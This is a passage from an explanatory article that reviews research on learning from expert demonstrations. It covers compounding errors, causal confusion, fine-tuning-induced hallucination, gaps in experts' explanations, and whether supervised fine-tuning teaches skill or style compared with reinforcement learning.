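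The policy with scattered mistakes is more dangerous, but it is also easier to rule out in training. Ten demonstrations of 100 steps contain 1,000 actions, and this policy has about a 0.004% chance of matching them all, compared with 90% for the other policy. So a policy that fits the data well is unlikely to be the kind whose mistakes compound.

Foster and colleagues make this precise for the loss that supervised fine-tuning uses, known as log loss. Because it depends on the probability of the expert's whole run of actions, keeping it small also keeps down the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in an episode. This chance is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first departure. If $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest total reward an episode can give and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses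 between, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\text{lost reward} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task, $T$, doesn't appear directly, but it can still affect the loss through $R$. If each step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If the whole task either succeeds or fails, $R$ is 1 however long it takes.

The result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in a given situation and one of the policies the learner can choose matches the expert exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the extra factor comes back. If the expert's actions vary and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. But Foster and colleagues prove that asking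 the expert during training, as DAgger does, can't improve on the worst case there either.

They also trained policies on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks did not increase the loss relative to the expert. In a simplified text-generation test, length made little difference, though the results were less clear.

The condition about matching the expert exactly is probably the hardest to meet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) studied the case where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert, so the best possible outcome is the closest available policy. They proved that next-token prediction can then do worse than that policy by a factor that grows with the length of the text. A modified version keeps the factor roughly proportional to the length, which is the best any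 training objective of this kind can do. A learner with unlimited computing power could avoid this growth.

Errors can grow much faster for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are quantities such as forces or angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. This is a worst case, and the walking figure, which also uses continuous actions, showed no such growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the proof as a reason to change more than the learning procedure. The policy can commit to several actions at a time, and the demonstrations can include deliberate departures from the expert's usual path.

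Language models are closer to the favourable case because they choose from a fixed set of tokens. Task length is therefore a weaker argument against fine-tuning on demonstrations than the $T^2$ bound made it seem. But all these guarantees assume that the learner sees the same situation as the expert and that the record shows what the expert was responding to.

### When the cause is missing or disguised

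de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give an example in which a policy drives worse because it can see more. A camera inside a car records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on the whole picture learns to brake when the light is on. An identical policy that can't see the dashboard has to find another clue, and learns to brake for pedestrians.

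The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts the driver's next action very well, because a driver who is braking will probably still be braking a fraction of a second later. Suppose a recording has 6,000 frames and the driver brakes 30 times, for a second or two each time. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking spell and on the first frame after it. That makes 60 errors, a rate of 1%. Yet a policy that follows this rule will never start to brake. Testing it on more recordings of the same driver won't reveal the fault, because the light predicts braking just as well in those.

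To test how common the problem is, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in several standard tasks. In the Atari game Pong, they drew it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies trained with and without this addition all predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower.

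They also cite a test by other researchers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures varied widely, so the difference in distance is stronger evidence.

The proposed solution is to train one network that can act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then find out which subset contains the real causes of the expert's actions. One way is to ask the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. Another is to let the network drive using different subsets and compare the results. Both methods need information beyond the original recordings. In the car example, switching the light on and off at random would be enough to show that the driver ignores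 it.

#### What only the expert could see

Covering the dashboard works because the image still shows the pedestrian. Suppose instead that the driver brakes after hearing a child shout from behind a parked van. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats a hazard like this as a hidden common cause of the braking and the dashboard light. A policy with no microphone can't learn the right rule from any number of demonstrations. DAgger wouldn't help much, since the expert would say "brake" when the policy's input looks just like hundreds of others labeled "carry on". The best copy would occasionally brake at random near parked vans.

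Written work also has causes that the demonstration doesn't show. The programmer who fixed the online shop may have returned `None` because a colleague mentioned that the shop sorts products by rating. If the prompt doesn't include the sorting code, the model can learn only how often programmers choose `None` in general.

A model can then compound the problem by treating its own output as evidence. In the medical notes discussed earlier, the doctor wrote "fever" after taking the patient's temperature, so the word is evidence about the patient. A model trained on such notes may guess "fever" because the word is common at that point, and then recommend treatment as if someone had taken the temperature. Ortega and colleagues introduced the term "causal delusion" for this kind of mistake, in which a model takes its own action for an observation.

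### Answers the model doesn't know

A similar problem can arise with facts. Suppose the prompt is "Where is Benedict located?" and the expert's answer is "Hubbard County". The expert knows this or has looked it up, but the model hasn't learned it and would have answered Louisiana or Texas. Training will raise the probability of "Hubbard County" after this question. It may also teach the model to answer any question about an obscure place with a confident name, because the expert's answer doesn't show whether the expert checked first.

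AI researchers including Leo Gao, in 2021, and John Schulman, in 2023, suggested that fine-tuning could cause fabrication, usually called hallucination, in this way. The opposite mismatch could train a model to withhold knowledge, as when an expert writes "I'm not sure" about something the model has already learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model, using short questions about facts from Wikidata. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question ten times. Each time, they showed it a different set of four example questions and answers first, then took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different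 proportions of unknown facts. The test questions and their answers weren't in any of these datasets, so a lower score meant that the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

The table gives the results when all the training facts came from one category. "Best point" means that the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, usually after five to ten passes through the data. "Full training" means 50 passes, by which time the model had memorized everything.

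| Before training, the model recalled these facts | All test questions, best point | All test questions, full training | Test facts it had always recalled, best point | Test facts it had always recalled, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

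After full training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. At the best stopping point, it had memorized few of the unknown facts, and removing them from a mixed dataset made almost no difference.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the mixed datasets. It predicts that a model that has memorized its dataset will be 44.2% accurate if all the facts were already known to it, and 28.6% accurate if all were unknown. Training on unknown facts also hurt accuracy on types of question that weren't in the training data, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. They took this as evidence that the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge.

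In another test, researchers took the half of a dataset whose answers the model didn't already know and replaced those answers with "I don't know". With training stopped at the best point, this raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers instead of 43, and 22 wrong ones instead of 57. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

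#### A habit, or damaged memory?

The study used one model, and a follow-up has cast doubt on its explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When half the training facts were unknown to the model, accuracy on facts it had known well fell about 15 percentage points from its peak, but accuracy stayed level when they left out the unknown facts.

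Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. Names made partly of code fell in between. If fine-tuning did harm by training the model to give answers it had no basis for, both sets should have done equal harm, since all the places were invented. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts mainly interfere with old facts about similar things. For example, training the model to place Bergadena in Greece makes it more likely to put Milan there too.

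That is strong evidence about why a model loses facts it had learned, but weaker evidence against Gao and Schulman, whose argument also covers questions whose answers the model never learned. This experiment didn't measure those. Other work suggests that models do pick up habits of answering. A 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble those it learned to give to unfamiliar questions in training. *PRISM* (2026), which reviews this research, also describes how training on obscure facts leads a model to give generic, plausible answers even when it has learned better ones. Interference and bad habits probably both contribute.

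In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of rewriting longer training answers to fit what a model already knows. Keeping only the claims that the model could consistently recall worked best. It reduced factual errors in two small models, largely preserved their general abilities and made them better at declining questions they couldn't answer. The last result is what one would expect if the original answers had been teaching the models to bluff.

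Developers have other ways to teach a model new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on familiar facts, saved a copy, and then penalized the model for drifting from the copy's output probabilities as it learned new facts. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty, while the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2.

Fabrication is therefore an avoidable side effect of learning from experts. But the easiest way to prevent it, removing whatever the model doesn't know from the demonstrations, also removes the facts a developer might have hired an expert to provide.

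### What experts leave out of their explanations

Studies of surgeons suggest that experts can't reliably write down everything they know and consider, even when they try. Asking them to do so is the simplest remedy for missing information, but it would probably still leave gaps.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards let them add anything they had missed. They then interviewed the surgeons in detail about each step, a method called cognitive task analysis, and used the interviews to make checklists of the essential steps and decisions.

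| Share of the checklist that each surgeon had described while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| How to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions to make | 43% | 25% | 38% |

The decisions included how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm and how to tell that the camera is having trouble getting round a bend. A learner who doesn't know these things could follow every step the surgeon described and still injure a patient.

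Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to practice, which lets people perform parts of a task without conscious attention, so that they can no longer easily report them. The study involved only three surgeons from one department and one interviewer, and no agreed list of steps existed to check the results against. The surgeons may also have left some things out because they thought them too obvious to mention.

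A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), compared three surgeons' teaching of a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the throat to open the airway, with a broader checklist that drew on interviews with three other surgeons. The teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. Careful questioning raised the share of all steps that surgeons described from 44% to 66%, so the average interview still missed a third. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that research in many other fields has found similar gaps in what experts say about their judgments and decisions.

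Questioning several experts fills in more of the gaps, but it is slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained interviewer needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. The retail specialist could hardly have done this in the three and a half hours allowed for each training task.

#### Written solutions as training data

Surgeons leave a lot out when they explain an operation, but a human learner can at least watch and ask questions. A language model usually has only the text. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested how well a model learns from solutions that experts wrote specifically to show their thinking. They asked volunteers who had once competed in mathematics contests to solve 50 hard problems and record their thoughts in great detail. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model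 with no special training in reasoning, on these solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems.

With human-written solutions as demonstrations, the model solved 5.5% of the test problems. It solved 19.3% when the demonstrations were 50 solutions to the same demonstration problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before answering. The human solutions were only slightly shorter, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

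The volunteers revised their work three times. They added headings such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach", then added a section on simple special cases, and then tried to make the order of the steps more like a real search for the answer. None of these changes helped, and scores for the revised versions ranged from 3.9% to 5.0%. Having another model insert self-checks into thousands of machine-written solutions didn't help either. Adding phrases that usually accompany careful thought did not teach the model to think more carefully, which makes this a case of surface imitation as defined earlier.

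Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem, and often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. The reasoning model's text shows each step as the model reaches it. A reader who already knows the answer may prefer the human version, but a model produces text from left to right, so it needs to work out the conclusion before stating it.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. QwQ and the model that learned from its text come from the same developer, which may have made the text easier for that model to learn. Du and colleagues still think that careful human-written reasoning could work, and they released all four versions of the data so that others could investigate what was missing.

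Copying finished solutions may fail partly because they leave out failed attempts. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 worked attempts, many with wrong final answers, with training on only the 421 that were right. Training on the full set led to scores of 50.0% and 53.3% on two sets of competition problems, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% for the correct attempts alone. The full set was more than twice as large, which could explain some of the difference. But keeping only the correct attempts also removed many of the long, exploratory ones on hard problems. Those are the most likely to show someone trying an approach, seeing that it doesn't work and choosing another, which an expert's finished solution normally leaves out.

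## Does fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations teach skill or style?

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can teach both skill and style, but style is much easier to teach. In experiments since 2023, a small set of examples was often enough to change how a model presents its answers. Performance on new problems improved mainly where pretraining on ordinary text had already given the model most of the ability it needed, and where the demonstrations showed the work behind each answer.

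### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *LIMA* that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could turn a language model into a competent assistant, when some developers were using millions. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people.

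"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMa, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 were answers, guides and stories from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers had a similar style.

Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial assistants. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as Google Bard's 58% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of LLaMa fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, filtering poor answers out of the training data raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding examples of the same kind made little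 difference.

This is good evidence that a small dataset can teach a model to behave like an assistant. It is weaker evidence that the model already had an assistant's knowledge and abilities, because the raters only said which answer they preferred, and the prompts were requests for things like recipes and parenting advice. Testing the rest of the hypothesis requires questions with checkable answers.

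### Copying ChatGPT

Several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked this claim with both raters and standard tests in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They then fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

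About 70 crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table shows their scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, where ChatGPT scored 31.

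| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The copies misled the raters because they had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original model to 98% for that copy. In one example, a copy compared two machine learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its description of them was completely inaccurate.

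Crowd workers without specialist knowledge or much time could easily miss such errors. The researchers had left out programming prompts because these workers couldn't review them reliably. Using GPT-4 as the rater gave similar results, so an automatic judge would not have solved the problem.

The narrow dataset worked much better, closing about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. Some of this improvement may still come from the form of the answers. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's score by teaching it to give shorter or longer answers.

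Starting from a larger model improved the results far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded, much like Zhou and colleagues, that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has.

### Small sets of reasoning traces

By 2025, developers could also fine-tune on reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which wrote thousands of tokens of working before each answer, including checks and abandoned approaches. This produced large gains on problems with checkable answers, whereas fine-tuning on ChatGPT's outputs had not.

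In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions, then any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They sampled 1,000 of the remaining examples from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

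The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Its score also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on a set of competition problems and from 49.0% to 56.6% on graduate-level science questions. By the researchers' grading, only 53.6% of the traces reached the right answer. They kept the rest to capture the process of reasoning.

Choosing the thousand examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30%. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain.

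*LIMO* (2025) reports similar results with 817 examples, reaching 57.1% on AIME problems and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark. It proposes that a few examples can bring out even complex reasoning if the model learned enough about the subject in pretraining and the examples show a good reasoning process.

#### Does the content of the traces matter?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested what a model learns from such traces by damaging 4,618 correct ones from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They changed either the content of the steps or their arrangement, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. When they rearranged steps, they left the finished solution at the end of each trace intact.

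| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the finished solution | 49.5% |
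| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

A model learned nearly as much from reasoning traces with wrong answers as from correct ones, but gained nothing when the steps were out of order. Training only on finished solutions, which included full explanations, made it worse than it was before training. When trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model imitated only their surface. It used phrases such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but was less accurate.

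Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that structure matters and content hardly does. When every digit in the training traces was random, the model could barely solve anything. The traces with wrong answers came from a good model attempting hard problems, so most of their steps were probably sound. Shuffling the steps also damages content, since a step may use a result that now appears only later. The experiment does show that a model can learn a great deal from examples with many local errors, as long as each step follows from the last.

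Small differences in these scores mean little. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues report a score of 16.7% for the original model, while Muennighoff and colleagues report 26.7% for the same model.

### New skill or better use of an old one?

A model seems unlikely to learn competition mathematics from 1,000 examples, half of them wrong. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) therefore interprets the *s1* result as showing that the model already had a latent ability to reason after pretraining. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for training that makes a model use an ability it already has.

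Elicitation can produce large gains. Suppose a model checks its steps and tries other approaches in only 5% of its attempts at hard problems. It solves 60% of problems when it does this and 20% when it doesn't, so it scores 22% overall. If fine-tuning makes it do this in 95% of attempts, its score rises to 58%, even though its success rate with each way of working is unchanged.

One test is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it sometimes succeeds, fine-tuning may only have made success more frequent. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar test by taking the most common of up to 64 answers from the original model, which still scored well below the fine-tuned one. But taking the most common answer can miss an ability that a model rarely uses. A model that solves a problem in 3% of its attempts has an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 64, but the method will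 still mark it wrong if an incorrect answer is more common. Counting any correct answer as a success could overstate the model's ability, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. A fair test would also have to check the working.

A second approach is to change the model's behaviour without further training. When the fine-tuned model was about to stop reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" to its text to make it continue. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. The gain is small, but it can't have come from new knowledge, because the word "Wait" contains no information about the problems.

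The results with damaged traces also favour elicitation, because wrong answers and random digits are unlikely to teach a model much mathematics. Li and colleagues found that updating fewer than 5% of a model's parameters worked about as well as updating all of them. This favours elicitation too, although a small update could still encode a new skill.

Results from larger datasets suggest that fine-tuning can teach skill. If it only brought out an ability the model already had, the gains should level off after a few examples. But a model of the same size fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, against 50.0% for the model fine-tuned on 1,000. The larger dataset also came from a better teacher model, so quantity may not explain the whole difference.

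Elicitation may also explain conversational style better than it explains reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews comparisons of models before and after they were trained as assistants, and finds that much of the difference lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens. It argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning taught a new skill would be success on a task whose rules could not have appeared in the pretraining data. Without such a task, an experimenter can change the rules after fine-tuning and test whether the model adapts.

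### Changing the rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In the paper's card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

For example, a jack counts as 10 in training, so a jack, a six and two fours add up to 24. When the jack counts as 11, the sum is 25, and the model has to find something like $(11 - 6) \times 4 + 4$. The prompt gives the new values, so a model that has learned the game has all the information it needs.

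In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It is trained to answer with compass points such as "north" and tested on turns such as "left". Both tasks have a text-only version and a version with images. In the image versions, the model is also tested on changes in appearance, with red cards after training on black ones and other cities after training on New York.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued training it with either more demonstrations or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows success rates on the changed tasks, except for navigation with new directions, where the scores count correct individual steps.

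| Change in the test | Start | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at every changed task, while reinforcement learning made it better, though it still solved only 15% of the card problems. The model could also revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. With one round of checking, reinforcement learning improved the score on new card values by 0.48 percentage points, and with ten rounds by 5.99.

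The two methods were also complementary. Reinforcement learning failed completely without some initial fine-tuning, because the model's answers rambled and the scoring program found nothing to reward. Nor could reinforcement learning undo the damage caused by too much fine-tuning.

#### Is the training data to blame?

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models could still do these tasks but had stopped using the instructions. If every training prompt says that jacks count as 10, a model can ignore that sentence without increasing its loss.

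They tested this with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A fine-tuned model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" as numbers or letters. The researchers then built a fake version of the game, in which the prompt instructed the model to answer with numbers but the program accepted only the original words. The model succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was answering with the original words despite the instructions.

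The next set of runs varied the instructions during training, naming the moves with random words and giving the face cards several values. Separate runs used demonstrations that included reasoning instead of answers alone. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, usual moves | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, usual values | Cards, values 11 to 13 |
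|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| Reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

Varied instructions almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves. But they did not help with cards worth 11 to 13, the change that Chu and colleagues had tested. Those values require sums that were absent from training, and the model got them right only after it was trained on demonstrations with reasoning. So the original failure had at least two causes. The model ignored instructions that never changed, and it had learned answers without a method for finding them.

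This supports fine-tuning as a way to pass on a skill, though not necessarily to create one. The reasoning demonstrations came from a model that had already learned each task by reinforcement learning, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. Their comparison may also have understated what reinforcement learning can do, since their run with a Llama model reached only 43% on the ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

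#### How many attempts does each method see?

The amount of data can also skew the comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics both ways and tested it on twelve kinds of problem outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning produced eight attempts at every problem, whereas a typical fine-tuning dataset would contain one correct solution to each. With one solution per problem, the fine-tuned model did worse on these tests than the model trained with reinforcement learning.

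To match the data, they then gave the fine-tuned model about 39,000 correct attempts, the number that reinforcement learning had found. This closed most of the gap, and adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the rest. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were right.

Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets help because they include rare methods. They used another model to label the method in each solution and found 138, most of them uncommon. Datasets with more attempts covered more of these methods, and models trained on them used the rare methods more often to solve new problems.

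Training on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, carried over less to other subjects than training on solutions from the same base model after reinforcement learning. A mixture of the two did best. With the full number of attempts, a mixture with 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement-learning model produced a student that outperformed that model, its main demonstrator, on the general tests.

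Some of these general scores may reflect formatting more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one fine-tuned model scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers. The same problem may have lowered other scores less visibly, which makes the average hard to interpret.

### What changes inside the model

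If fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities, it might leave much of a model's internal processing unchanged. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, before and after fine-tuning on four separate tasks. Each layer's activity is a list of numbers, and two such lists have a cosine similarity of 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The similarity between the activity before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or higher in all three layers measured.

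The changes looked larger through a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity down into a few active features at a time, many of which people can interpret. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task, the features' similarity to those before fine-tuning was 0.87 in an early layer, 0.83 in a middle layer and 0.56 in a late one. Fine-tuning on mathematics and on refusing harmful requests showed a similar pattern and also changed features unrelated to the task.

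One would expect larger changes near the output if fine-tuning mainly affects how a model expresses what it has already computed. But late layers can also contribute to that computation, and the autoencoder was built for the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately.

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) studied the same question by pretraining models on nine mixtures of text and fine-tuning them all on the same instructions. They checked whether the mixtures that gave the best scores before fine-tuning still did so afterwards. A correlation of 1 between the scores before and after would mean that fine-tuning left the relative scores unchanged.

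Across 20 tests, the average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with a billion. It was consistently above 0.5 for science and common sense, but lower for tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. This fits a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis limited to certain subjects. What a model learned in pretraining largely determines how well it later does in science, while fine-tuning can reorganize how it handles some language tasks. The figure for any one test is very uncertain because there were only nine mixtures.

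### Copying the expert less closely

Training a model to copy an expert's solution word for word may do harm if the model already has much of the ability it needs. A problem usually has several good solutions, and ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards the one in the dataset. Several newer methods reduce this pressure.

The simplest, DFT, weights each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. In the earlier bug fix, the model gave `None` a probability of 0.3 and an unusual word in the comment 0.05. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a token up in proportion to one minus its probability, so the pushes are 0.7 for `None` and 0.95 for the unusual word. DFT's weighting reduces them to 0.21 and about 0.05, so the model learns about four times as much from `None`, the token that matters, as from the unusual word.

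*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second adjustment that applies to whole problems. The model attempts some of the training problems several times, and a program checks each attempt. The more often the model succeeds on a problem, the less weight the expert's solution gets. The model's correct solutions are also added to the training data. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

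| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | RASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.7% | 13.5% | 24.2% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.0% | 19.4% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from the simple token weighting, but the choice of starting model matters far more than the choice of method. Qwen2.5-Math was already specialized for mathematics before this training and Llama was not, and none of the methods made up for that difference when both models were trained on the same 10,000 solutions.

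These methods have a drawback. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.01, DFT hardly trains the model on that token, yet the token may reflect expert knowledge the model lacks.

*SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to control this trade-off by setting a minimum probability for each of the expert's tokens and otherwise keeping the original model's preferences. With a minimum of 0.6 in the bug fix, `None` would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the wrong answer `0` would fall from 0.6 to about 0.34 instead of to zero. Expert tokens already above the minimum keep their original probability as the target.

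They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with 36,000 demonstrations in mathematics, code, science and general reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the science score from 82.7% to 87.1% but lowered the competition mathematics score from 52.0% to 42.3%, even though a quarter of the demonstrations were mathematics. The softer method raised the science score to 88.3% and the mathematics score to 55.3%.

With another model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate on computer terminal tasks from 7.3% to 16.0%, while the softer method raised it only to 9.3%. But ordinary fine-tuning also cut the model's score on a test of calling software tools from 40.2% to 21.1%, while the softer method preserved it. When a skill is largely new to a model, closer copying may teach more of it but also destroy more of what the model could already do.

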